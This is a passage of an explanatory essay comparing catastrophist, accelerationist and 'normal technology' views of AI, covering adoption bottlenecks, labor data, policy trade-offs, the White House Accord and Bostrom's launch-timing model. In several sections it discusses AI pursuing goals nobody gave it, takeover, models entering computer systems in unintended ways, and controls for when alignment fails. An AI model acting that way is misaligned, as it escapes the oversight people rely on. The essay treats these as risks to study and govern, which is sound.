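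Some obstacles are legal and organizational rather than technical. AI as Normal Technology points to air traffic control, which still uses equipment from the middle of the 20th century even though delaying modernization is enormously costly. An AI that improved its own design would not remove the causes of such a delay.

### How one slow step limits the whole

Suppose a company needs 100 days to bring a product to market, and AI makes 80% of the process ten times faster. Those 80 days become eight, but the other 20 don't change, so the whole process takes 28 days. It is about 3.6 times faster, not ten times. The result depends heavily on how much of the process AI can speed up:

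| Share of the process AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share is ten times faster | If that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 20× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |

If AI can help with only a fifth of the work, even a perfect AI would have little effect. But a 3.6-fold gain across the economy would be enormous, so we can't conclude from bottlenecks alone that AI will be like earlier technologies.

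Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI usually speeds up steps that aren't the main cause of delay. They argue that earlier software has already made much office work faster, and that the remaining delays often come from regulation. Gains can also cancel out. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write twice as many motions, the case may take as long as before.

The table holds the process fixed, but companies can change it. If design work takes a week instead of a year, a firm might submit five designs for approval at once and keep whichever passes first. Factory owners eventually made this kind of change with electricity, but it is unclear how long it will take with AI.

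### What earlier great powers gained from technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar argument to rivalry between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (reviewed in Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Ding argues that countries gained most when they spread a general-purpose technology across many parts of their economy. He disputes the theory that countries rise by dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits of being first.

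For example, Germany led the world in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers. Ding attributes this largely to how widely American industry adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to the many engineers it trained to use them. He thinks the United States is also better placed than China to spread AI, because it can train people with the necessary skills throughout its economy.

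Ding's history seriously challenges the expectation that the inventor of the best AI will automatically become the strongest power. But there have been only a few industrial revolutions to study. They unfolded over decades, and in each one people had to spread the technology because it could not spread itself. Ding also explains long-run economic growth, so his argument does not rule out a sudden military advantage.

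### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, but the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, while a doctor who wants advice from ChatGPT can just ask. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

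Narayanan and Kapoor read similar surveys differently, noting that doctors' use of AI includes transcribing dictated notes. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys probably asked different questions of different doctors. Even the higher figure shows only that doctors consult AI, since a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot is still responsible for the patient.

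The stronger part of the reply is about who needs to adopt AI. In *AI 2027* the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already know how to use their own models and face little regulation. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. If adoption by a few organizations is enough for dominance, slow adoption by hospitals and courts doesn't prevent it. But armed forces also have to test equipment, train people and change how they fight before a contract gives them a working weapon.

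The project admits that industry has more barriers, especially where someone has to build robots and refit factories, but expects AI to help overcome them. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, summarizes a May 2025 debate in which Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team argued that profit and rivalry between the United States and China would push obstacles aside. In the team's scenario, both countries create special economic zones with fewer restrictions. Such zones could plausibly remove obstacles like permits and zoning rules, but they could not shorten a five-year medical trial to a month.

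### What people have done with AI so far

Adoption figures can support both sides because they measure different things. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI made those hours a quarter more productive, labor productivity would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, the range Narayanan gives. AI as Normal Technology adds that almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. These figures are now old, and people have since gained access to agents that can work for hours.

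Revenue is better evidence than the number of users because people rarely keep paying for something useless, which is why Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark. He found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, much faster than large companies normally grow. OpenAI's $50 billion a year is still less than 0.05% of world output, though it would pass $4 trillion in four years if it kept tripling annually. Revenue can also come from a few heavy users, such as programmers, so it does not show how widely AI has spread.

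The productivity figures are unremarkable so far. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, though only 0.3% in manufacturing. Over the full year, the increase was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average since 1947, and it implies that productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the other three quarters. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggested that weak hiring may be holding productivity back. Swings this large could easily hide an AI effect of half a percentage point.

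### Missing jobs and low unemployment

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, although employers had almost stopped adding jobs and payrolls fell by 6,000. If AI had displaced large numbers of workers who could not find other jobs, unemployment would be higher. But *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

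Both figures can be right. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off, and graduates who cannot find an office job don't count as unemployed if they take another kind of job or stay in school.

It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused. The decline goes back to April 2023, when AI could do little office work on its own and interest rates had just risen sharply. The trend before the pandemic might have slowed anyway. Economists could learn more by checking whether the same firms cut hiring most in the jobs AI does best.

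Employers have begun to attribute some cuts to AI. In an S&P Global survey, the percentage of businesses that had reduced their staff because of AI over the past year was 5 points higher than the percentage that had increased their staff because of it. The balance in S&P's previous report was neutral or slightly positive. Larger firms increasingly expected AI to reduce their staff, while small and medium-sized firms expected it to increase theirs. The survey counts companies rather than jobs, so it doesn't show how many people lost work.

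Companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a Challenger, Gray & Christmas count cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. This is a small share of all layoffs, since American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count could be too low, because many companies give no reason for their cuts, or too high, because investors may prefer AI to poor sales as an explanation.

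None of this evidence strongly favors either side. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both expected a fairly ordinary economy until AI could work independently at the level of top humans.

### Tests of paid work

AI may have had little effect on the economy because people are slow to adopt it, or because it still can't do most jobs. Tests that use real paid work help separate these explanations. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and people judge whether their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test appeared. Less than a year later, in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

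The agents had generous conditions, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticize their work. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. Human judges turned out to be necessary, because an automated judge passed 17.9% of the work by another model, GPT-5.5, while people passed only 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a room, but its 3D model was badly malformed.

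The 15.8% success rate suggests that lack of ability still explains much of AI's small economic effect. This may not last, because the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold, from 1:39 to about 1:5.3. Another rise of the same size would take the success rate to about 58%.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) ran a related test in *We tried to automate Epoch*, giving models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available points on average. That score can make the work look more useful than it is, because an employer who receives a chart with a third of its requirements missing may have to redo it.

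The clearest evidence about adoption comes from work that AI already does well. Programmers took up AI quickly, and 62% of those in one survey that the AI Futures Project cites already used it to help write code. Adoption has been slower in radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but Narayanan notes that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, even though nobody seems to have identified an ability in which radiologists beat AI. Programmers can try a tool alone and undo its mistakes, while hospitals have to consider licenses, liability and patients. The speed of adoption therefore seems to depend on the field as well as on what AI can do.

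### If AI could do its own adapting

People had to learn to use earlier technologies, and they had to redesign factories to suit the electric motor. An AI that worked as independently as a good employee might help with its own adoption by studying a firm's records, writing the software that connects it to the firm's systems and asking colleagues when something was unclear. The AI Futures Project argues that AI is easy to adopt for this reason, much as a lawyer can consult a new paralegal without rebuilding the office. New companies staffed mostly by AI could also compete with old ones that were slow to change.

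*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes the normalists' comparison of AI with past technologies on similar grounds. It argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this does not prove they will stay gradual. We can learn little from electricity's early decades about a technology that can eventually do the work of spreading itself.

But laws and customers' distrust can slow the adoption of even an excellent AI worker. A hospital, for example, may not employ an unlicensed surgeon, however skilled. Narayanan and Kapoor also think slow adoption will slow invention. They argue that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over two decades of increasingly difficult driving. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* frames the issue as whether companies can develop AGI in the lab alone. If they can't, AI that acts on its own will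 arrive only after many people have let weaker versions practice on real work. ChatGPT already gets some practice from hundreds of millions of daily conversations, but few of them show whether its advice worked.

The supply of chips would also limit how many AI workers could run at once. Todd estimated in early 2026 that the world had enough computing power for the equivalent of about 100 million human workers with GPT-5's abilities, or roughly 3% of the world's workforce. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, there would be enough for a billion such workers in just under two years, though more capable workers may each need more computing power.

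Narayanan and Kapoor hold that external limits would apply even to AI that improves itself, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone builds such AI.

### Signs that slow adoption is giving way

The thresholds in the last column are rough, but people could agree on better ones now, before they see the results:

| Measurement | Latest figure | A sign of rapid change |
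|---|---|---|
| Share of American working hours in which people use generative AI | 0.5 to 3.5% (August 2024) | Above 25%, including in regulated work |
| Freelance projects AI completes to a professional standard | 15.8% | Above 50%, with clients buying the results |
| Growth in US productivity | 2.1% in a year | At least 4% for several years, in many industries |
| Job tasks for which robots are cost-competitive | 0.3% | Doubling every two years, which would reach almost 10% in a decade |
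| Rent for an Nvidia H100 chip | About $2 an hour (early 2026) | Rising toward the wages of the people AI replaces |

The table includes the chip price because Todd estimates that one H100 can run about ten AI workers as capable as GPT-5. If those workers could replace people who earn $50 an hour, employers would bid the price far above $2.

If AI completed most freelance projects well in tests but working hours and productivity hardly changed for years, the normalists would be right that the main limits lie outside the technology. They would be wrong if productivity jumped within a year or two of those results. Researchers could measure the delay directly by recording when AI first does a task reliably and when half the organizations that do that task have handed it over to AI.

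Such statistics would give little warning of a decisive strategic advantage, because the economy could look ordinary while one company or army pulled ahead. More useful signs would be how many months the leading developer is ahead of its closest rival, how long armed forces take to put a new model into service, and whether defenders can repair security flaws as fast as AI finds them.

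## How strategy changes if a premise is false

Catastrophists want treaties, limits on computing power, more alignment research and halts to AI development. Accelerationists want companies to race ahead, investors to spend heavily and governments to regulate lightly. The US government has adopted much of the accelerationist program. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration's July 2025 plan called for removing regulations that hinder American leadership in AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order to protect AI companies from complying with differing state laws.

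Both programs depend on the six shared premises. We can suppose each premise false in turn to see which policies would lose their purpose and which dangers and benefits would remain.

### If intelligence is not one general ability

If AI's abilities are broad but uneven, developers have to train each one separately. Governments could then restrict training in the most dangerous fields, such as hacking and virology, without halting AI as a whole. They would still need to act, because an AI that was superhuman only at designing viruses could help a terrorist kill millions of people. Alignment research would also take more work. If skills transfer poorly between fields, good behavior may also transfer poorly, so a developer who trained a model to be honest about software could not assume it would be honest about medicine.

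Accelerationists would no longer have a single goal to race toward. The company with the best programming model would not necessarily have the best medical one. Investors who wanted cures would do better to pay for medical data and laboratories than for a general model they hoped would also excel at medicine.

### If scaling stops paying

Limits on computing power appeal to catastrophists because large data centers are easier to find than small research teams. If larger training runs stopped producing better models, these limits would be much less useful. AI might stop improving, leaving less to restrain, or developers might improve it with new methods that need too few chips for the limits to cover. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research into better algorithms, as Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Governments would find that ban much harder to enforce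 than limits on computing power.

Accelerationists would lose more than catastrophists. Companies are investing close to $1 trillion a year, partly with borrowed money, because they expect better models to pay for it. Data centers could still run existing models, but those built for giant training runs might never earn back their cost. People would still benefit from today's AI and face the risk that criminals misuse it.

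If scaling still worked but chips or electricity ran short, each chip would matter more, so a treaty that limited chips would slow AI more effectively.

### If AI passes people in decades, not years

If superintelligence is decades away, catastrophists would still have a reason to want it stopped or made safe, but a halt today would be premature. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Catastrophists could use the extra time to train more alignment researchers and develop better theory, though methods designed for today's models might not work on those of 2060. Governments could pass ordinary laws and correct them as they learned.

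Andreessen's argument about deaths from delay would still apply to whatever medicine AI produced. But most people who are old now would die before the largest benefits arrived, no matter how hard companies raced. Companies that had borrowed against revenue expected in 2028 could go bankrupt even if AI eventually did everything they had promised.

### If AI research does not speed itself up

Without a self-sustaining research loop, a six-month lead over rivals would be a much smaller advantage, and they could catch up. Being first would bring temporary profits rather than lasting dominance, which would weaken the case for racing whatever the risks.

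Catastrophists would have less reason to fear a sudden jump in AI ability. Developers would be more likely to notice a dangerous tendency in a weak model before they built a strong one. Treaties would also be easier to enforce, because a small secret project could not quickly multiply its own researchers. Human researchers with enough chips might still build superintelligence and lose control of it, but there would probably be more warning.

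### If AI does not acquire goals of its own

If training reliably produced AI that carried out long tasks without pursuing goals nobody gave it, an AI takeover would become much less likely, and the main argument for a halt would fail. The attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to believe that current training does this, but developers might yet develop training that does.

The risks of misuse and concentrated power would remain, and obedience could make them worse. An obedient AI might help a terrorist build a weapon or a president cancel an election. Catastrophists would need to worry less about AI's goals and more about who commands it. One of their possible remedies, a single international project with sole permission to build advanced AI, would become harder to defend, because it would give its directors enormous power in order to prevent a danger that had receded.

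Accelerationists would have a stronger case for light rules on testing models for hidden goals, but not for light rules on who may use them. If AI also proved unable to carry out long tasks reliably, the automated economy they hope for would not happen, and neither would the takeover that catastrophists fear.

### If capability does not soon become power

If Ding is right that countries gain most by spreading a technology through their economies, there would be no point in racing for dominance. A government should then care less about having the best model for a few months and more about training workers and helping firms adopt AI. Accelerationists might save more lives by speeding up clinical trials than by releasing the next model a year sooner.

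Catastrophists would have less need for nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through export controls, licenses or bans on releasing a model's parameters. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail anyway, because many organizations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. Nonproliferation would also leave thousands of products dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect them all, as when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. They instead recommend resilience, or preparing society to limit the damage from many kinds of shocks. If AI is a normal technology, they consider inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and concentrated power far more important than the catastrophic risks.

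If Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong, some of their remedies would be dangerous. Publishing a model's parameters weakens monopolies and helps defenders, but nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and doubt that compromise can resolve it. They would cautiously promote open models for now and be ready to change course.

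People can also support the normalists' policies while rejecting their premise. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that those policies may be right precisely because AI is not normal, since a country cannot safely slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their attacks.

### The cost of being wrong

People who act on a false premise can strengthen what they oppose. Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that catastrophists did this by warning that AGI was imminent. He says the warnings gave AI companies free publicity, helped make them rich and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation.

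Marcus partly blames this hype for a dispute over military AI. Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and for drones that act without human oversight, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus adds that talk of doom distracted people from cybercrime and misinformation, and that they may ignore the warnings when AGI does arrive.

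It is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed. Accelerationists were promising AGI too, and customers paid for models because they did useful work. Some of Marcus's reasons for thinking AGI distant look weaker now. In 2025 he could hardly find a field in which language models acted without human intervention, but a year later agents were working on research projects for days. Still, much of his charge would stand if the catastrophists were right about AGI, because even a true warning that AI will decide who dominates the world gives governments a reason to want it first.

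Rejecting a true premise could be worse. A government that dismissed rapid progress might let companies release dangerous models before anyone had built safeguards. Williams leans toward skepticism, but he concedes that he knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective and thinks this should weigh heavily on collective decisions. Catastrophists who wrongly doubted that AI would soon cure major diseases might likewise underestimate how many more people would die under a halt.

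### A choice between two policies

Suppose a government can either prepare for fast AI or build general resilience. The benefits and costs are in the same invented units:

| Policy | Cost | Saves if AI is fast | Saves if AI is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for fast AI | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| General resilience | 5 | 40 | 30 |

After subtracting the costs, preparation is worth 90 if AI is fast and −10 if it is slow. Resilience is worth 35 or 25. If *p* is the chance of fast AI, the expected values are:

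- Preparation: 90*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 10
- Resilience: 35*p* + 25(1 − *p*) = 25 + 10*p*

The two policies have the same expected value, about 29, when 90*p* = 35, so preparation is better once the chance of fast AI exceeds about 39%.

If the government could first run a perfect test of whether AI will be fast, it would prepare after a yes, for a value of 90, and build resilience after a no, for a value of 25. With a 39% chance of fast AI, the expected value is about 50. That is about 21 more than without the test, or about twice the cost of preparation.

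A test that gave the right answer 80% of the time, whichever was true, would still be worth about 13. But tests are worth less to people who are already fairly sure. If the government thinks there is a 10% chance of fast AI, even a perfect test is worth only 5.5, because without it the government would choose resilience and usually be right. Any test is worthless if the result comes too late to act on.

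### What the example leaves out

The government might be able to adopt both policies. Suppose they overlap so much that together they save only 100 if AI is fast and 30 if it is slow. After their combined cost of 15, they are worth 85 or 15. Adopting both is then better than either policy alone when the chance of fast AI is between about 17% and 83%. The perfect test is also worth less, about 8 instead of 21 at the same 39%, because the government is already protected against both outcomes. Some policies can't be combined, such as banning open models and promoting them.

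The example also treats "fast AI" as one event, although it depends on several premises. Suppose it requires all six, and someone considers each 80% likely. The chance that all six are true is 26% if the premises are independent, and 80% if they are either all true or all false. Resilience is the better choice at 26% and preparation at 80%, so the decision depends on how closely the premises are linked. They are partly linked, since a failure of scaling would also slow AI's progress and weaken the research loop.

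Finally, some losses are permanent. People can rebuild after a financial crash, but not after extinction. If preparation saved 1,000 units instead of 100, it would be the better choice whenever the chance of fast AI was above 3.5%. A permanent ban on superintelligence might also be an irreversible loss if superintelligence would have been safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject basing decisions about AI risk on probability estimates. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but AI catastrophe has no comparable past events and no precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgments that can differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them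 are wrong.

The criticism of false precision is fair, but a government that refuses to estimate a probability still has to choose. In the example, choosing resilience over preparation makes sense only if the chance of fast AI is below 39%, even if the government never estimates that chance.

### Whether to plan for short timelines

Some people plan mainly for AI that arrives soon, even if they think it will probably arrive later. They reason that their actions matter more if it arrives soon, because few others will have time to help. If it arrives later, more people can work on the problem and correct earlier mistakes.

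Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and a month of their work would do five times as much good if it is. Work aimed at near AGI then has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for work aimed at distant AGI. They should plan for near AGI even though they don't expect it. If the work did only three times as much good, its expected value would be 0.6, and they should plan for distant AGI.

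Sarma and colleagues describe a related argument for preparing early. If AGI came in the early 2030s and governments were unprepared, the harm could be severe. If it came in 2050, governments that had prepared early would still have useful experts and ways to test AI.

One argument against giving short timelines too much weight is that premature rules can favor large companies over new ones and discourage inventions that nobody will ever know about. Because these harms are hard to see, people can use short timelines to justify almost any amount of precaution.

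Another objection is that action may matter less if AGI is extremely close. A four-year program to train safety researchers won't help if AGI arrives in two years. The argument therefore supports only preparation that can finish in time, such as testing existing models.

Forecasts can also influence events. Sarma and colleagues note that Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips, became a target that companies felt they had to meet. Announcing that AGI is near may attract money that brings it nearer. Someone who sees a 20% chance that AGI is near may have good reason to plan for it, but should not tell the public that it is likely.

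### Policies that both sides support

In their joint essay in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams endorsed several policies despite their different expectations:

- Fund alignment research, and develop ways to control AI that work even if alignment fails.
- Keep current AI from controlling critical systems on its own, including nuclear weapons, data centers and government decisions.
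- Require leading developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors test models during and after training.
- Protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers.
- Build enough technical expertise in government to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Help useful AI spread through the economy, which also lets defenders use it.
- Watch for rapid improvements in AI that a company keeps secret.

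Most of these measures would be useful whichever premises turned out to be false. An auditor might discover that a model pursues goals nobody gave it, or might find only ordinary security flaws, which are also worth fixing. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues for building government capacity now, while experts still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive and what form it will take.

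The teams still disagree about how well AI can be controlled without alignment. The *AI 2027* team expects other methods to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it considers solving alignment extremely important. It might eventually let AI make important decisions, but only after rigorous proof that the AI was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other forms of control to help manage AI's effects. The list also omits the most disputed policies, such as halts and limits on computing power.

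Narayanan and Kapoor argued against emergency measures in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. According to the blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, they object that such measures restrict activity because of harms that have not happened, limit the freedom of people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. Waiting for harm is sensible when people can repair it, but it is a poor rule when the harm might be permanent.

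### Commitments that depend on evidence

Governments and companies can agree in advance to act if they see certain evidence, without first settling every dispute. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that planners who expect AGI to arrive late should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

They recommend basing different policies on different evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, before a company releases it. Help for workers can respond to job losses and falling wages, but governments must set up the programs and funding beforehand. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts.

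A useful commitment would specify the tasks, the success rate and who does the measuring. Without those details, people could disagree widely about how close AI is to meeting the trigger about software projects. At the recent pace, the best models' time horizon on METR's tasks would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, early in 2027, but that is at a 50% success rate. At 80%, OpenAI's records of real work suggest a horizon of only about 16 minutes.

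Sarma and colleagues advise against making the response automatic. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy, and people disagreed about what each one meant. A government could instead leave room for judgment by promising a public review within 30 days and a temporary restriction unless officials explained in writing why the restriction was unnecessary.

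### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

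The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. They match the jointly endorsed policies only in part:

| Jointly endorsed policy | The companies' commitment |
|---|---|
| Independent audits during and after training | Hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
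| Ways to control AI even if alignment fails | Announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Disclosure to the public | The auditor reports to the board committee; none of the four layers requires publication |
| Protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers | Not among the four layers |
| Keeping AI from controlling critical systems | Controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways |

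The companies also said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The biggest difference is that the joint essay calls for legal requirements, while the accord is voluntary. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense. A voluntary promise is weakest when a company has a strong reason to break it, as when an auditor finds a serious problem a week before a release and a rival is about to launch its own model. The published commitments also do not specify any test result that would require a company to slow down.

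The accord leaves the administration's accelerationist policy in place. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump used the occasion to support building data centers quickly. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Still, the accord's deadlines are specific enough that outsiders can soon ask each company whether it has hired an auditor.

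### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's analysis shows how the same premises can support either speed or delay. He supposes that superintelligence may kill everyone but will cure aging if it does not. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching increases life expectancy if

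(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The startling figure therefore depends on the assumption that superintelligence would cure aging, which many people who expect powerful AI might doubt.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die in each year of delay, but safety research lowers the risk from AI. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected deaths than it causes. In a simple version of his model with a starting risk of 50%, the best delays are roughly:

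| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | 20 months | 1% |

Waiting achieves little if safety research is nearly useless, and a short wait is enough if it is very productive. Long delays make sense when its productivity is between these extremes. Two people could therefore agree about everything AI will be able to do, and about today's risk, but disagree about whether to launch now or in nine years because they expect different results from safety research.

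Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore often favors reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Neither camp is likely to be satisfied. Catastrophists may doubt that anyone could safely contain the system during the pause, and companies in a race may refuse to pause when they are about to win.

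He also models a launch that depends on tests, where a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing catastrophe. Suppose that risk is equally likely to be 10% or 80%. If the system passes one test, the chance that its risk is 10% rises from 50% to 82%. If the two possibilities were 10% and 20%, a pass would raise that chance only to 53%. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but are poor at distinguishing between similar levels of risk. They help only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when a system fails.

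In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He adds that most people would not accept a large risk of extinction for a chance to live a thousand years, and that Bostrom never asks whether they consent. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

Bostrom writes that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself imply any particular policy, and he left the question of future generations for later work. In a preface to an online version, he added that he might never do that work. Häggström considers such disclaimers a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion.

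Counting future people can reverse the result. In the first row of the table, where research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, it was best not to delay at all. If future people counted equally and would outnumber those alive now by 99 to 1, it would be best to wait as long as research kept lowering the risk, leaving aside other threats to humanity. The assumptions about AI are the same in both cases, so the change comes entirely from a value judgment.

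Häggström's demand for consent is reasonable for a decision that could kill everyone, but a long delay also puts people at risk without their consent. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, because they are least likely to survive the wait.
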